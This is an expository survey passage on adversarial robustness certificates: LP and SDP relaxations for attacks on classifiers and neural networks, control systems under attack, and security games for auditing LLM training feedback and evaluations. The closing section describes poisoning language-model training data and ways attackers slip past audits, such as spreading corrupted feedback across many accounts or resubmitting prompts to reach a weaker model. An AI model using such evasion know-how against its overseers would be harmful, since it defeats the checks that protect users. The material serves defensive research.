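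Torkamani states that the relaxation is exact when there are two classes, but the limit on the attacker's changes can break this. Suppose a single object has two features, each of which gives the correct label a lead of 1.5, and the training requires a lead of at least 1. An attacker who can change one feature reduces the lead from 3 to 1.5, which still meets the requirement. The relaxed attacker half-changes both features, half-mislabels the object, and makes it fall short of the requirement by 0.5. Torkamani's proof replaces the limit with a penalty per change, which preserves the LP's value but does not guarantee that a whole-number solution reaches it. The programme remains safe because it can only overstate the damage.

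In Torkamani's experiments, training the classifier to expect changes to 20 per cent of the features raised its error rate on unaltered data by less than one percentage point in two of the three data sets. In the third, a collection of political blogs, the error rate fell slightly, possibly because the blogs had changed between training and testing. Under attack, this classifier did better than both an ordinary linked classifier and a robust one that ignored links. Random changes hardly affected any of the methods, so the harm in the other tests came from the attacker's choice of features, not from the number of changes.

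### Attackers who change the links

Torkamani left attacks on the links as an open problem. *Robust Collective Classification against Structural Attacks* (Zhou and Vorobeychik, 2020) addresses it. The paper's main example is a social network in which malicious accounts can hide by cutting their ties to each other or by linking to honest users.

Their classifier is an associative Markov network. Each account i has a score a_ik for each label k, based on its own features, and each link between two accounts with the same label k adds a nonnegative bonus w_k. The classifier picks the labelling with the highest total. In training, the true labelling should outscore every false one by at least the number of accounts that the false one gets wrong. The defender minimises ½‖w‖² + Cξ, where w contains all the weights, ξ is the largest shortfall from this requirement and C now sets how much the shortfall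 counts.

Finding the largest shortfall requires choosing the worst false labelling and the worst set of deleted links together. Let y_ik be 1 if the false labelling gives account i the label k, and let e_ij be 1 if the link between i and j is kept. The bonus for that link is w_k y_ik y_jk e_ij, which contains a product of three variables.

Zhou and Vorobeychik replace each product with a new variable z_ijk that may not exceed any of the three factors. The attacker wants it to be as large as possible, so it equals the smallest factor. When all factors are 0 or 1, the smallest one is the same as the product, and nothing has changed except that the problem is now linear. With ŷ for the true labels and D for the number of links he can delete, the attacker's problem is

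maximise Σ (a_ik − ŷ_ik)y_ik + Σ w_k z_ijk − Σ w_k ŷ_ik ŷ_jk e_ij
subject to Σ_k y_ik = 1 for every account,
Σ (1 − e_ij) ≤ D,
z_ijk ≤ y_ik, z_ijk ≤ y_jk and z_ijk ≤ e_ij,

apart from terms that do not depend on his choices.

The relaxation consists of letting labels and links take fractions. The dual then has a variable for each account, several for each link and one for the limit on deletions. The classifier's weights appear only in the attacker's objective, so the dual's constraints are linear in the weights and the dual variables together. Because of the term ½‖w‖², the merged problem is a convex quadratic programme instead of an LP, but standard solvers handle these efficiently too. (In the programme printed in the paper's appendix, the dual variable for the deletion limit has the coefficient D where it should have the total number of links minus D. Anyone who copies it would be planning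 for an attacker who has to leave D links, not one who can delete D.)

### How much the fractions exaggerate

The relaxation is exact for two labels when there is no attacker, but with an attacker it can be inexact even for a single link. Suppose two linked accounts are both malicious, each account's own features give the correct label a lead of 1, and the link bonus is 1 for either label. No false labelling causes a shortfall, whether or not the attacker deletes the link. The imagined attacker, however, can delete half the link and label each account half malicious and half honest. The smallest factor is then 1/2 for each label, so the false labelling gets a total bonus of 1 while the true labelling gets only 1/2, and the resulting shortfall is 0.5.

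Zhou and Vorobeychik bound this exaggeration in general by turning the fractional attack into a real one through randomised rounding and showing how much of the damage remains. Each round has two steps.

1. Draw a label k, a choice between "keep" and "delete", and a threshold between 0 and 1, all at random.
2. Give label k to every unlabelled account whose fraction for k is at least the threshold, and apply the drawn choice to every undecided link whose fraction for it is at least the threshold.

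The rounds continue until every account and link is settled. An account ends up with label k with probability y_ik, and a link survives with probability e_ij, so the terms without products keep their value on average. Linked accounts often receive the same label because they share a threshold. With K labels, the chance that both ends of a link get label k and the link survives is at least z_ijk/(K + 4). The real attack therefore keeps at least a sixth of the link bonuses when there are two labels. From this Zhou and Vorobeychik conclude that the relaxed optimum exceeds the true one by at most

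C × (number of links) × (largest link bonus) × (K + 3)/(K + 4),

with the bonus taken from the best classifier against real attacks.

The argument has a gap, because the rounding respects the limit on deletions only on average. With two separate copies of the two-account example and one permitted deletion, the fractional attacker deletes half of each link. The rounding treats equal fractions identically, so half the time it deletes both links, which the real attacker cannot do. Rounding only the labels and leaving the links as fractions avoids the problem, but gives a slightly weaker bound, without the factor (K + 3)/(K + 4). For fixed labels the damage is linear in the links, so some real set of at most D deletions does at least as much damage as the fractional one. At worst, the real attack then loses all the link bonuses.

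For two labels, the rounding argument would improve this bound by only a sixth. Both bounds are loose in practice. One network in the experiments has about two links per account, so the overstatement could reach about twice the largest link bonus for each account. The certificate does not depend on either bound.

When the attacker can add links, Zhou and Vorobeychik keep the problem small by allowing new links only between accounts with different true labels, since a link between accounts with the same label should help the classifier. This reasoning holds if the link bonus is the same for every label. But if linked accounts earn a bonus of 2 when both are labelled honest and 1 when both are labelled malicious, a new link between two malicious accounts adds 2 to the score for calling both honest and only 1 to the score for the correct labels. The restriction then excludes a useful attack,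 and the certificate may fail. Requiring equal bonuses for all labels would restore it.

### Accuracy with and without attacks

Zhou and Vorobeychik tested the classifier on news articles, university web pages and two citation networks, each with about 850 to 1,200 items in two classes. During training they assumed an attacker who could change 10 per cent of the links. They plot the accuracies, averaged over 20 random splits of the data, instead of listing them.

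After an attacker changed a small share of the links, the ordinary network classifier was less accurate than an SVM that ignored links. The robust version lost accuracy much more slowly and remained more accurate than the SVM even when the attacker changed a relatively large share of the links. The attacks did more damage when the items' own features were less informative, because the classifier then depended more on links.

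Zhou and Vorobeychik compared the robust classifier with a graph convolutional network, a neural network that combines information from linked items, on data without an attack. The robust classifier was more accurate on the news articles and slightly less accurate on the web pages. About 10 per cent of the links between news articles connected different classes, and such misleading links do less harm to a classifier trained to withstand them. When Zhou and Vorobeychik removed most of these links, the neural network improved, and its lead on the web pages became significant. How much accuracy the robust classifier loses when there is no attack therefore depends on how clean the data are.

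Another attack, designed for graph neural networks, alters the training data as well. It hardly affected the robust classifier but severely damaged the neural network, and a neural network trained on simulated attacks did not withstand it either.

*AuditVotes* (2025) gives figures for a similar weakness. On 30 target papers in a citation network, an ordinary graph convolutional network was right 79 per cent of the time. Its accuracy fell to 53 per cent when the attacker changed one link for each target, and to 24 per cent when the attacker changed two. The best defence in the comparison, which takes a vote over many randomly altered copies of the citation network, stayed at 83 per cent throughout. The attacks didn't change the accuracy of another voting method either, but it was only 17 per cent.

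*Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) seeks guarantees through exact methods instead of a relaxation. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) also seeks guarantees, but divides the links into partitions so that each link the attacker inserts or deletes affects only one partition. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) still describes certified guarantees for graphs as limited. It also points out that many models assume the attacker can rewrite arbitrary links, which a real attacker may not be able to do. A spammer, for example, can cut his own ties but usually not those between two strangers. In Zhou and Vorobeychik's programme, the defender can account for this by fixing e_ij at 1 for every link outside the attacker's control, which keeps the problem linear and makes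 the policy less cautious.

### Spy or spammer

A classifier can also use an intruder's behaviour over time. *A Game-Theoretical Approach for Finding Optimal Strategies in an Intruder Classification Game* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2012) models a network with a file server that holds sensitive data and a less important mail server. The defender counts an intruder's attacks on the file server during n time slots, and classifies him as a spy if the count reaches a threshold T and as a spammer otherwise. A spy chooses his number of attacks H, while a spammer attacks the file server at random with known probabilities.

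The spy gains c_a from each attack and loses c_d if the defender catches him. The defender's payoff is the negative of the spy's, minus an expected loss μ(T) from mistaking spammers for spies. Because μ(T) depends only on the defender's threshold, the spy's best response to any fixed mixture of thresholds is also the response that harms the defender most, even though the game is not quite zero-sum.

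Let β_T be the probability that she uses threshold T. Her worst-case policy solves the LP

minimise Σ μ(T)β_T − t
subject to t ≤ c_d(β_0 + … + β_H) − c_a H for every H from 0 to n,
Σ β_T = 1 and β_T ≥ 0.

The right-hand side of the first constraint is the spy's expected cost if he attacks H times. At the optimum, t is the lowest cost he can achieve, which Dritsoula and colleagues call δ.

They want to show that this policy is also the defender's side of a Nash equilibrium. For that, the spy needs a mixed strategy that achieves δ and also leaves her no threshold that would serve her better than β. They add the second requirement to his problem as a constraint and call the lowest cost he can then achieve δ_const. The proof that it equals δ runs

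δ ≤ δ_const ≤ δ_relax ≤ δ.

The first inequality holds because an additional constraint cannot lower a minimum. The second follows from the dual of the constrained problem, a maximisation with a non-negative variable y_T for each threshold. Writing q = β + y turns the condition y ≥ 0 into q ≥ β. The relaxation drops this constraint and keeps only q ≥ 0, so the maximum over the larger set, δ_relax, is at least as high as the dual's maximum.

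The last inequality uses the fact that β is optimal. Let W(β) be the defender's worst expected loss under β, and |q| the sum of the entries of q. The relaxed objective can be written as

δ − |q| × (W(q/|q|) − W(β)).

No mixture of thresholds has a lower worst loss than β, so the bracket is never negative and the objective never exceeds δ. The chain of inequalities begins and ends with the same number, so all its values are equal.

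The relaxation loses nothing here, whereas fractional deletion lowered the score in the spam example from 5 to 4.5. It loosens a limit on the dual prices instead of giving the attacker new options. The relaxation relies on β being optimal. For any other β, the defender could improve by moving towards a better mixture, so the dual is unbounded and no strategy for the spy meets both requirements.

Dritsoula and colleagues show that an optimal policy always has one of two simple forms, so the defender only has to compare about 2n candidates. In one example there are seven time slots, c_a is 1, c_d is 15, an intruder is a spy with probability 0.2, a false alarm costs 23, and spammers hit the file server in 10 per cent of slots. The defender uses each threshold from 2 to 7 with probability 1/15. With the remaining probability, 0.6, she sets the threshold at 8, which nobody can reach, and so calls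 every intruder a spammer. The spy attacks once with probability 0.08, twice with probability 0.76 and more than twice with probability 0.16. For two or more attacks, his probabilities are proportional to the spammer's, so he imitates a spammer at the attack counts the defender might use as thresholds.

The defender's worst loss in this example is 2.09, of which 1 comes from the spy and 1.09 from false alarms (all amounts are divided by the probability that the intruder is a spy). This limit holds whatever the spy does, but it depends on the assumed behaviour of the spammers. If they hit the file server in 20 per cent of slots, the defender loses 4.74 with the same policy, compared with 3.14 with the best policy for that rate.

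*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) presents a later, more general version in which the attacker chooses among attacks described by several observed features. It gives an efficient algorithm that finds every Nash equilibrium. The defender still randomises over thresholds, and the results still depend on how non-attackers behave.

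## Certificates for neural networks and control systems

The effect of changing one input to a neural network depends on all the other inputs, unlike in the spam filter, where deleting a feature changed the score by a fixed amount. The network passes its input through several layers of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit computes ẑ, a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant, and passes on z = max(0, ẑ). The last layer gives a score for each class, and the network picks the class with the highest score.

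Suppose an attacker can raise or lower each input number, such as the brightness of a pixel, by at most ε. To make the network choose a wrong class, he minimises the correct class's lead in score. The inputs he can reach form a box, which linear constraints describe. But each unit's response has a kink at zero, so the set of scores he can reach is not convex, and finding his best attack is NP-hard. Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, enlarged this set into a polytope that an LP can search. Other methods have since improved on their results, but the relaxation is still a standard starting point.

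### The triangle

Suppose the planner knows that a unit's weighted sum stays between ℓ and u under every permitted attack. If ℓ and u have the same sign, the unit is either always off (z = 0) or always on (z = ẑ), and there is nothing to relax. If ℓ is negative and u is positive, Wong and Kolter replace z = max(0, ẑ) with

z ≥ 0, z ≥ ẑ and (u − ℓ)z ≤ u(ẑ − ℓ).

These inequalities describe a triangle. Its two lower sides are the unit's real response, and its upper side is the straight line between the ends of that response. The imagined attacker may choose any point in the triangle, including unit values that no real input produces.

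For a unit with ℓ = −1 and u = 1, the last inequality becomes z ≤ (ẑ + 1)/2. At ẑ = 0 the true output is 0, but the imagined attacker can set z as high as 0.5. The error is largest there and falls to zero at both ends of the range. Doubling the range doubles the largest error.

Errors can grow from layer to layer. Suppose the input x lies between −1 and 1, the first unit computes z₁ = max(0, x), and the next two compute z₂ = max(0, 2z₁ − 1) and z₃ = max(0, 2z₂ − 1). All three weighted sums range from −1 to 1. The values at x = 0.75 are as follows.

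| Unit | True output | Highest output the relaxation allows | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| z₂ | 0.50 | 0.875 | 0.375 |
| z₃ | 0 | 0.875 | 0.875 |

Each of the later units doubles the error it receives and adds 0.125 from its own triangle.

Such errors can prevent a network from being certified. Suppose the correct class leads by 0.8 + max(0, 4x − 3) − z₃. In the real network, z₃ always equals max(0, 4x − 3), so the lead is 0.8 for every input. At x = 0.75, max(0, 4x − 3) is 0, but the imagined attacker can set z₃ to 0.875, which gives a lead of −0.075. The planner therefore cannot certify the network, even though no real attacker can fool it.

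### A bound to train against

Solving an LP for every training example and every wrong class would take far too long. Wong and Kolter instead use a feasible solution of the dual, which by weak duality gives a lower bound on the correct class's lead over the wrong one.

They show that the dual has the form of a network run backwards. The calculation starts from the lead and works back through the layers, recording how sensitive the lead is to each unit. A unit that is always on passes its sensitivity back unchanged, and one that is always off passes back zero. A unit that can switch passes back its sensitivity multiplied by u/(u − ℓ). (The dual leaves some freedom in the multiplier, and this choice makes the calculation a single pass.) The certified lead is then

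the lead at the original input, with each switching unit replaced by a straight line of slope u/(u − ℓ) through zero,
minus ε Σ |s_j|,
minus Σ |ℓ_i| r_i.

Here s_j is the resulting sensitivity to input j. For a switching unit that counts against the correct class, r_i is how much the lead falls per unit of ẑ_i. For all other units, r_i is zero. The second line is the most the attacker can gain by shifting the inputs, and the third accounts for the triangle relaxation.

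For example, suppose the lead is 1.2 − max(0, x), with an original input of 0 and ε = 1. The multiplier is 1/2, so the certified lead is 1.2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.2. The real attacker can reduce the lead to exactly this value by choosing x = 1.

The same calculation, applied layer by layer, supplies the limits ℓ and u. It matters that these limits are good. In one of Wong and Kolter's small random networks, the true range of an output was 1.81 to 1.85, but a simpler method, which lets every unit vary independently within its own range, gave −11.68 to 13.47. The triangles gave a range close to the true one when ε was small, but a much looser one as ε grew and more units could switch.

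The certified lead changes smoothly enough with the network's weights that the defender can train the network on it with the usual gradient methods. As in the four-step recipe, this merges the attacker's dual with the defender's minimisation. However, the merged problem is not an LP, because the weights of successive layers multiply each other, so training may stop at a local optimum. The certificate still holds in that case, because the bound is valid for any weights.

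Wong and Kolter tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), sensor data on human activities (HAR) and photographed house numbers (SVHN). The attack in the table, projected gradient descent, changes the input in small steps that increase the network's loss. All figures except ε are error rates in per cent.

| Data | ε | Ordinary network, no attack | Ordinary network, attacked | Robust network, no attack | Robust network, attacked | Robust network, certified limit |
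|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.07 | 81.68 | 1.80 | 4.11 | 5.82 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 9.36 | 81.85 | 21.73 | 31.63 | 34.53 |
| HAR | 0.05 | 4.95 | 63.82 | 7.80 | 21.52 | 21.90 |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 16.01 | 83.43 | 20.38 | 33.74 | 40.67 |

(For SVHN, the paper's text gives a limit of 42.09 per cent instead.) The true worst-case error lies between the last two columns, because a particular attack can only understate it and the relaxation can only overstate it. These columns differ by 0.4 points for HAR and 7 for SVHN. Without an attack, the error rate rose only slightly for digits but more than doubled for pictures of clothing.

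The LP could certify nothing about the ordinary networks on three of the four data sets. It worked on the robust networks partly because training had adapted them to the LP. In the last hidden layer of the digit network, about 90 per cent of the units were always off, so their triangles caused no error. Some of the accuracy was therefore probably lost in making the network easier to certify rather than harder to fool.

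The certificate can also help detect attacks while the network is in use. If it proves that no shift of up to ε changes the predicted class, the input cannot be an example altered by at most ε that the network would have classified correctly as something else. Flagging every input without this proof catches all attacks of this kind, but also flags some harmless inputs.

The certificates hold only for changes within the limit ε. Wong and Kolter point out that earlier researchers had fooled face recognition with specially made glasses, and other networks with simple rotations. Such attacks change some inputs by much more than ε, so they fall outside the box. The method also scaled poorly. Training the digit network took about five hours on one graphics processor, between a hundred and a thousand times as long as ordinary training.

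### Considering units jointly

The triangles treat each unit separately, although the same inputs drive many units. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, start from an exact description of a unit:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ ẑ and z(z − ẑ) = 0.

The last condition makes z equal to either 0 or ẑ, but it contains products of variables. Raghunathan and colleagues replace each product with a new variable and collect these variables in a matrix. They then require only that the matrix be positive semidefinite, which is true of every matrix of actual products. This gives a semidefinite programme (SDP), a more general kind of convex problem than an LP. Because the matrix condition applies to the units jointly, a high value for one can limit the values the attacker can choose for another.

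In the paper's example, two inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and two units compute max(0, x₁ + x₂) and max(0, x₁ − x₂). The attacker wants to maximise the sum of the two outputs, which can be at most 2. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, each true output is 1, but the triangle relaxation allows 1.5 for each, or 3 in total. Changing x₂ raises one unit's input and lowers the other's by the same amount, but the triangle relaxation bounds each unit separately and so leaves out this trade-off. The semidefinite programme (SDP) partly accounts for it and allows about 1.21 for each unit, or 2.41 in total.

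For a single unit, the SDP is no tighter than the triangle, which is already the smallest convex set that contains the unit's response. If the weighted sum ranges from −1 to 3, the triangle allows an output of up to 0.75 at ẑ = 0, and the SDP allows up to 0.87. The SDP's advantage appears in networks with many units. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in a random network with n inputs and n units, the LP's bound grows at least in proportion to n², while the SDP's bound grows no faster than n^1.5.

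They compared the two relaxations on 1,000 handwritten digits with ε = 0.1. The table shows the percentage of digits on which an attack succeeded and the percentage each relaxation could not certify.

| How the network was trained | Attack succeeded | SDP could not certify | LP could not certify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against an earlier semidefinite bound | 15 | 20 | 97 |
| Against Wong and Kolter's LP bound | 18 | 20 | 22 |
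| Against simulated attacks | 9 | 18 | 100 |

The SDP helped most on networks that had not been trained against the LP bound. For the network that had, it reduced the uncertified share by only two percentage points. Digits that the SDP could not certify tended to be closer to misclassification under attack, so a stronger attack might have succeeded on some of them.

The SDP took about 25 minutes per digit on a four-core processor, compared with five for the LP. At that rate, the SDP would take 17 days to check 1,000 digits on one machine. Raghunathan and colleagues also report that standard solvers could not handle the SDP for convolutional networks, the usual type for images. Wong and Kolter's LP bound had already certified an error of at most 5.8 per cent for such a network, much lower than any figure in the table. Here, being able to use a better network reduced the certified error more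 than a tighter relaxation did.

### Certified training in 2026

Researchers now often use one relaxation to train a network and another to certify it. To certify a trained network, they combine fairly tight relaxations with branch and bound, which picks a unit that could be either on or off, treats the two states as separate cases, and relaxes each case again. Branch and bound gives an exact answer if it runs to the end, but the time needed can grow exponentially.

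Certified training methods mostly use interval bound propagation (IBP), which gives each unit a lowest and highest value and lets it vary between them independently of the other units. Wong and Kolter had dismissed such bounds as too loose to be useful for robust classification. Yet De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, notes that the loosest relaxations work best in training, which he calls counter-intuitive. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, cite an earlier explanation that tighter relaxations make the training objective less continuous and harder to optimise. They also cite evidence that training with IBP produces networks on which IBP's bounds are relatively tight.

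Training with IBP alone greatly reduces ordinary accuracy. The leading methods therefore mix the IBP loss, which is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, with the loss under simulated attacks, which is a lower bound. The mixture may understate the worst-case loss, so it is not a certificate, but the defender can still certify a policy after training, whatever method she used to find it.

Melis and colleagues call their version AD-CERT. They first train a "teacher" network on simulated attacks. A second network then learns to give the same class probabilities under attack as the teacher gives for the unaltered image, while IBP keeps it easy to certify. Besides MNIST, they used CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small colour images, and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes according to *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026). Certified accuracy is the share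 of images for which a verifier proves the network right under every permitted shift. All accuracies are in per cent.

| Data | ε | Teacher, no attack | AD-CERT, no attack | AD-CERT, attacked | AD-CERT, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.47 | 99.25 | 98.55 | 98.53 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.43 | 98.85 | 94.64 | 93.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 88.67 | 79.21 | 68.39 | 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 73.55 | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 |
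| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | 46.78 | 40.06 | 31.14 | 28.19 |

These were the best certified accuracies in the comparison, except on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, where a specialised architecture called SortNet reached 40.39 per cent. On digits with ε = 0.1, the certified error has fallen from Wong and Kolter's 5.82 per cent to 1.47, and the error without an attack is lower too. On colour images with ε = 8/255, the network's ordinary accuracy is still 20 points below its teacher's, and the verifier can certify barely a third of the images.

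On colour images, the teachers withstand simulated attacks slightly better than the certified networks, but almost nothing can be proved about the teachers. De Palma's verifier certified 1.2 per cent of the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images for a teacher trained with ε = 2/255, and none for one trained with 8/255. The corresponding certified networks reached 64.4 and 35.8 per cent. A defender who chooses the teacher gets better accuracy on every test she can run, but has no guarantee against untried attacks.

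Recent progress has been uneven. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy is 9 points higher with AD-CERT than with IBP alone at ε = 2/255, but only 0.6 points higher at ε = 8/255. On colour images, AD-CERT leads De Palma's CC-Dist, the best earlier method for ReLU networks, by only 0.3 to 0.5 points. Chance could account for much of that lead, because the 95 per cent confidence intervals for CC-Dist's certified accuracy, from six training runs in each of these settings, extended 0.2 to 0.5 points either side of the mean.

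Differences in tuning can matter more than this. CC-Dist certified 64.6 per cent of CIFAR-10 images with ε = 2/255 in De Palma's paper, but 59.8 per cent when Melis and colleagues ran it with their settings. They acknowledge that more tuning might reduce the gap. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) had already found that many published comparisons used poorly tuned settings, and built a common benchmark to correct this. Melis and colleagues took most of their figures for older methods from that benchmark.

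The methods also let the defender choose how cautious to be during training. When Melis and colleagues gradually reduced the weight on the IBP loss on Tiny ImageNet, accuracy rose both with and without an attack. Certified accuracy also rose at first, which shows that too much caution in training can weaken even the certificate. It then fell sharply once the weight was too low to keep the network easy to verify.

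Tighter relaxations have so far helped verification much more than training. De Palma mentions research showing that networks trained with them can represent more functions, and a recent attempt to overcome the difficulty of optimising them. But all the methods in Melis and colleagues' comparison train with IBP in some form, except SortNet, which relies on its architecture.

### Attacks on a control system

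A certificate for a controlled machine has to cover what happens over time. In Athanasopoulos, Laverty and colleagues (2026), *Safety Certificates for Systems under Attack via Stackelberg Set Games*, the state of a system, such as the frequency of a power grid, changes at each step according to

next state = Ax + Bu + c + Ed + δ,

where x is the current state, u the control input, c a constant, d an ordinary disturbance such as a change in demand, and δ whatever the attacker adds. The defender chooses a safe set of states, bounded by flat faces whose directions are fixed and whose positions she can adjust. The attacker sees her choice and then selects a set of possible values for δ, subject to a budget. He might allow himself large changes to the frequency, or smaller changes to both the frequency and the power.

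The payoff is a safety margin, so here a larger margin is better for the defender. If the margin is positive, the controller can bring the system from any state in the safe set to a point at least that far inside every face, whatever disturbance and attack occur. The controller can therefore keep the system in the set indefinitely. If the margin is negative, the set is not safe.

Although both players choose from a continuum of sets, a finite number of LPs solves the game exactly, for three reasons.

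1. The system is linear and the sets have flat faces, so the controller only has to cope with combinations of corners: a corner of the safe set, an extreme disturbance and a corner of the attack set. For any combination in between, it can use the corresponding average of its controls.
2. As the defender moves the faces, the corners of her set move linearly until a face appears or disappears. Her choices therefore fall into finitely many regions, within which the constraints are linear. The attacker's choices divide in the same way.
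3. Within each of the attacker's regions, the margin is a concave function of his choice. If he mixes two attack sets, the defender can mix her controls, so the margin is at least the average of the two original margins. His best choice is therefore always at a corner of a region.

The defender solves one LP for each of her own regions and keeps the best result. Each LP includes every corner of every attacker region, with the same safe set and margin t for all of them. If she solved a separate problem for each attacker region, she could choose a different safe set each time, and the result would be too optimistic.

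Athanasopoulos and colleagues illustrate the method with a model of frequency regulation that has a generator, a battery and two state variables. At each step, the attacker may change the frequency by up to α₁ and the power by up to α₂, with α₁ + 2α₂ ≤ 0.6. Only three of the attacker's choices matter: no attack, (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.3). The defender's choices fall into two regions, one where her safe set is a rectangle and one where it is a hexagon, formed by cutting off two corners. The best rectangle has a margin of 0.48 and the best hexagon 0.64. Against that hexagon, the attacker does equally well by using the whole budget on frequency or on power. Splitting it equally would leave the defender a margin of 0.76.

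This method's certificate can overstate what a real attacker can do, even though the method, unlike the triangles, does not add impossible attacks to the model. The certificate assumes that the attacker can use his full attack set at every step, however long the attack lasts, and that the worst disturbance may coincide with the worst attack. It also covers every state in the safe set, including corners that the system may never reach. As in the earlier games, the certificate stays valid for a weaker attacker, but the safe set may be overcautious. Athanasopoulos and colleagues tested the method only on a simplified model, without data from real attacks, so they do not estimate the size of this effect.

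The certificate can also be wrong in the other direction, by overstating the margin. The margin of 0.64 applies only if the controller observes the disturbance and the attack before it acts. If it observes only the state, the best margin is 0.16, and the hexagon is no better than the rectangle. A planner who wrongly assumes that the controller observes the attack is relaxing the defender's constraints, so a planner in doubt should use 0.16.

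The number and size of the LPs may also become a problem. Even with two state variables, the LP for the hexagon has 292 variables and 1,471 inequalities if the controller sees the attack. A box has four corners in two dimensions but more than a million in 20, so a large power grid would need a simpler description of the safe set or a relaxation like those used for neural networks.

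## Auditing training data and AI evaluations

The attacks on classifiers and neural networks so far mostly changed the inputs to a trained model. An attacker can also poison a model by corrupting the data it learns from. Developers train large language models on internet text and on the judgements of annotators, who compare or rate answers. Kim and colleagues cite research in which about 250 poisoned examples were enough for a successful attack, even as models and data sets grew. In other research they cite, poisoning 1 to 5 per cent of the human feedback shifted a model's answers.

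Developers cannot recheck everything, so Kim and colleagues propose treating AI oversight as a security game. Their paper appeared in 2026 in a conference track for early ideas, and it contains no experiments, theorems or worked examples.

### Three proposed games

| Stage | Attacker | Targets | Scarce resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | People who corrupt human feedback | Feedback samples and annotators | Checks and relabelling |
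| Evaluation | Someone who exploits lightly reviewed areas, or plain uncertainty about where a model fails | Task domains such as coding, medicine and law | Human experts and weaker models that act as reviewers |
| Deployment | Malicious prompts, or worst-case failures | Tasks | Capable models, limited by cost, speed and usage quotas |

In the training game, the developer commits to an audit policy and the attacker then decides which samples to corrupt. In an earlier version of the paper, Kim and colleagues point out that the attacker has to act before the audit, which they see as a chance to catch the corrupted samples. The developer also needs to know how much harm each sample would do. Kim and colleagues suggest using influence functions, which estimate how a model would change without a given sample, but they expect noise and collusion among annotators to make the harm difficult to estimate.

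Adding up the estimated influence of individual samples can badly understate the danger. Suppose an attack works if at least 250 corrupted samples survive, the attacker submits 300, and the developer checks 5 per cent of all samples at random. About 285 survive, so the attack succeeds. Removing any one of them would change nothing, so each has an estimated influence close to zero. To keep the bound from the budgeted-attack LP safe, the developer could value each sample at 1/250 of the total damage. The certified loss is then 1.14 times the total damage, so the bound is uninformative.

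Auditing annotators can work much better. If the developer discards all of an annotator's work after finding one corrupted sample, an attacker who submits 300 corrupted samples from one account escapes detection with a probability of about two in ten million. This defence depends on how many accounts he can control, because if he uses 300 accounts with one sample each, about 285 samples survive again.

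In the evaluation game, suppose one reviewer can check one domain before each release and catches every failure there. An unreviewed failure does harm of 2 in coding and 10 in medicine. Against an attacker who picks one domain, the best policy is to review coding with probability 1/6 and medicine with probability 5/6, which limits the expected harm to 1.67. If failures instead occur by chance, in 30 per cent of releases for coding and 2 per cent for medicine, this policy results in average harm of 0.53. Always reviewing coding would reduce that to 0.2, but an attacker who noticed could then cause harm of 10 in medicine. Kim and colleagues want the allocation to reflect rare, severe failures more than the average error, which favours the randomised policy.

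Treating chance as an attacker can still understate the possible harm. The standard game allows only one attack, but a model can fail in both domains at once, and the first policy then allows expected harm of 3.33, twice the certified amount. To cover this case, a planner has to plan for two attacks. She would then always review medicine, which limits the harm to 2.

Another weakness of random assignment in the deployment game is that an attacker can try again. If a capable model handles 90 per cent of sensitive requests and a weaker one handles the rest, someone who submits the same prompt ten times has a 65 per cent chance of reaching the weaker model at least once. The developer could prevent this by sending every repeat of a prompt to the same model. Kim and colleagues expect that deployment will need games with several stages, and that developers will have to learn the models' risks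 while using them.

### Assuming a strong attacker

All three games assume that the attacker knows the defender's policy. Kim and colleagues justify this assumption as a conservative design principle. They concede that nobody outside a company can fully observe its audits, but people can often learn something about which samples or annotators it rechecks.

The assumption is cautious if the attacker wants to make the model as misaligned as possible, because the game is then zero-sum. But an annotator may only want to save effort or promote a product. For attackers with their own aims, the assumption can be optimistic, as it was for the attacker with gains of 2 and 8.

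Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that security games assume a very strong adversary, and they leave open what guarantees are possible against weaker or more realistic ones. A certificate against the strong attacker also holds against a weaker one with the same aim, but a developer can't learn from it how much lower the loss would be, or how many fewer audits she would need if she planned for the weaker attacker.

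### Poisoning a model while it learns

In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) derive a certificate for a model that keeps learning from new data. Each new data point comes from an attacker with probability ε and from an honest source otherwise. The attacker sees the model's current parameters, θ, and can adapt each poisoned point to them, but the point must lie within a permitted set. He wants to maximise the model's long-run average loss.

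His problem is an LP with infinitely many variables, which describe how often the model has each value of θ and what he does there. The dual assigns a price λ(θ) to each value. Let ℓ(θ) be the loss, and suppose that some number c satisfies

ℓ(θ) + average of λ(next θ) − λ(θ) ≤ c

for every θ and every permitted attack. The long-run average loss is then at most c. To see why, add up the inequality over many steps. Each λ cancels with the one from the next step, except at the beginning and end, and these two make no difference to a long-run average if λ is bounded.

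For example, suppose a model estimates an average by moving a fraction η of the way towards each new point. The honest points average 0, the attacker's points must lie between −1 and 1, and he wants the highest possible estimate, so ℓ(θ) = θ. With λ(θ) = θ/η, the left-hand side equals ε times the attacker's point, which is at most ε. If he supplies 1 per cent of the data, he can raise the estimate by at most 0.01 on average, and he reaches that limit by always submitting 1.

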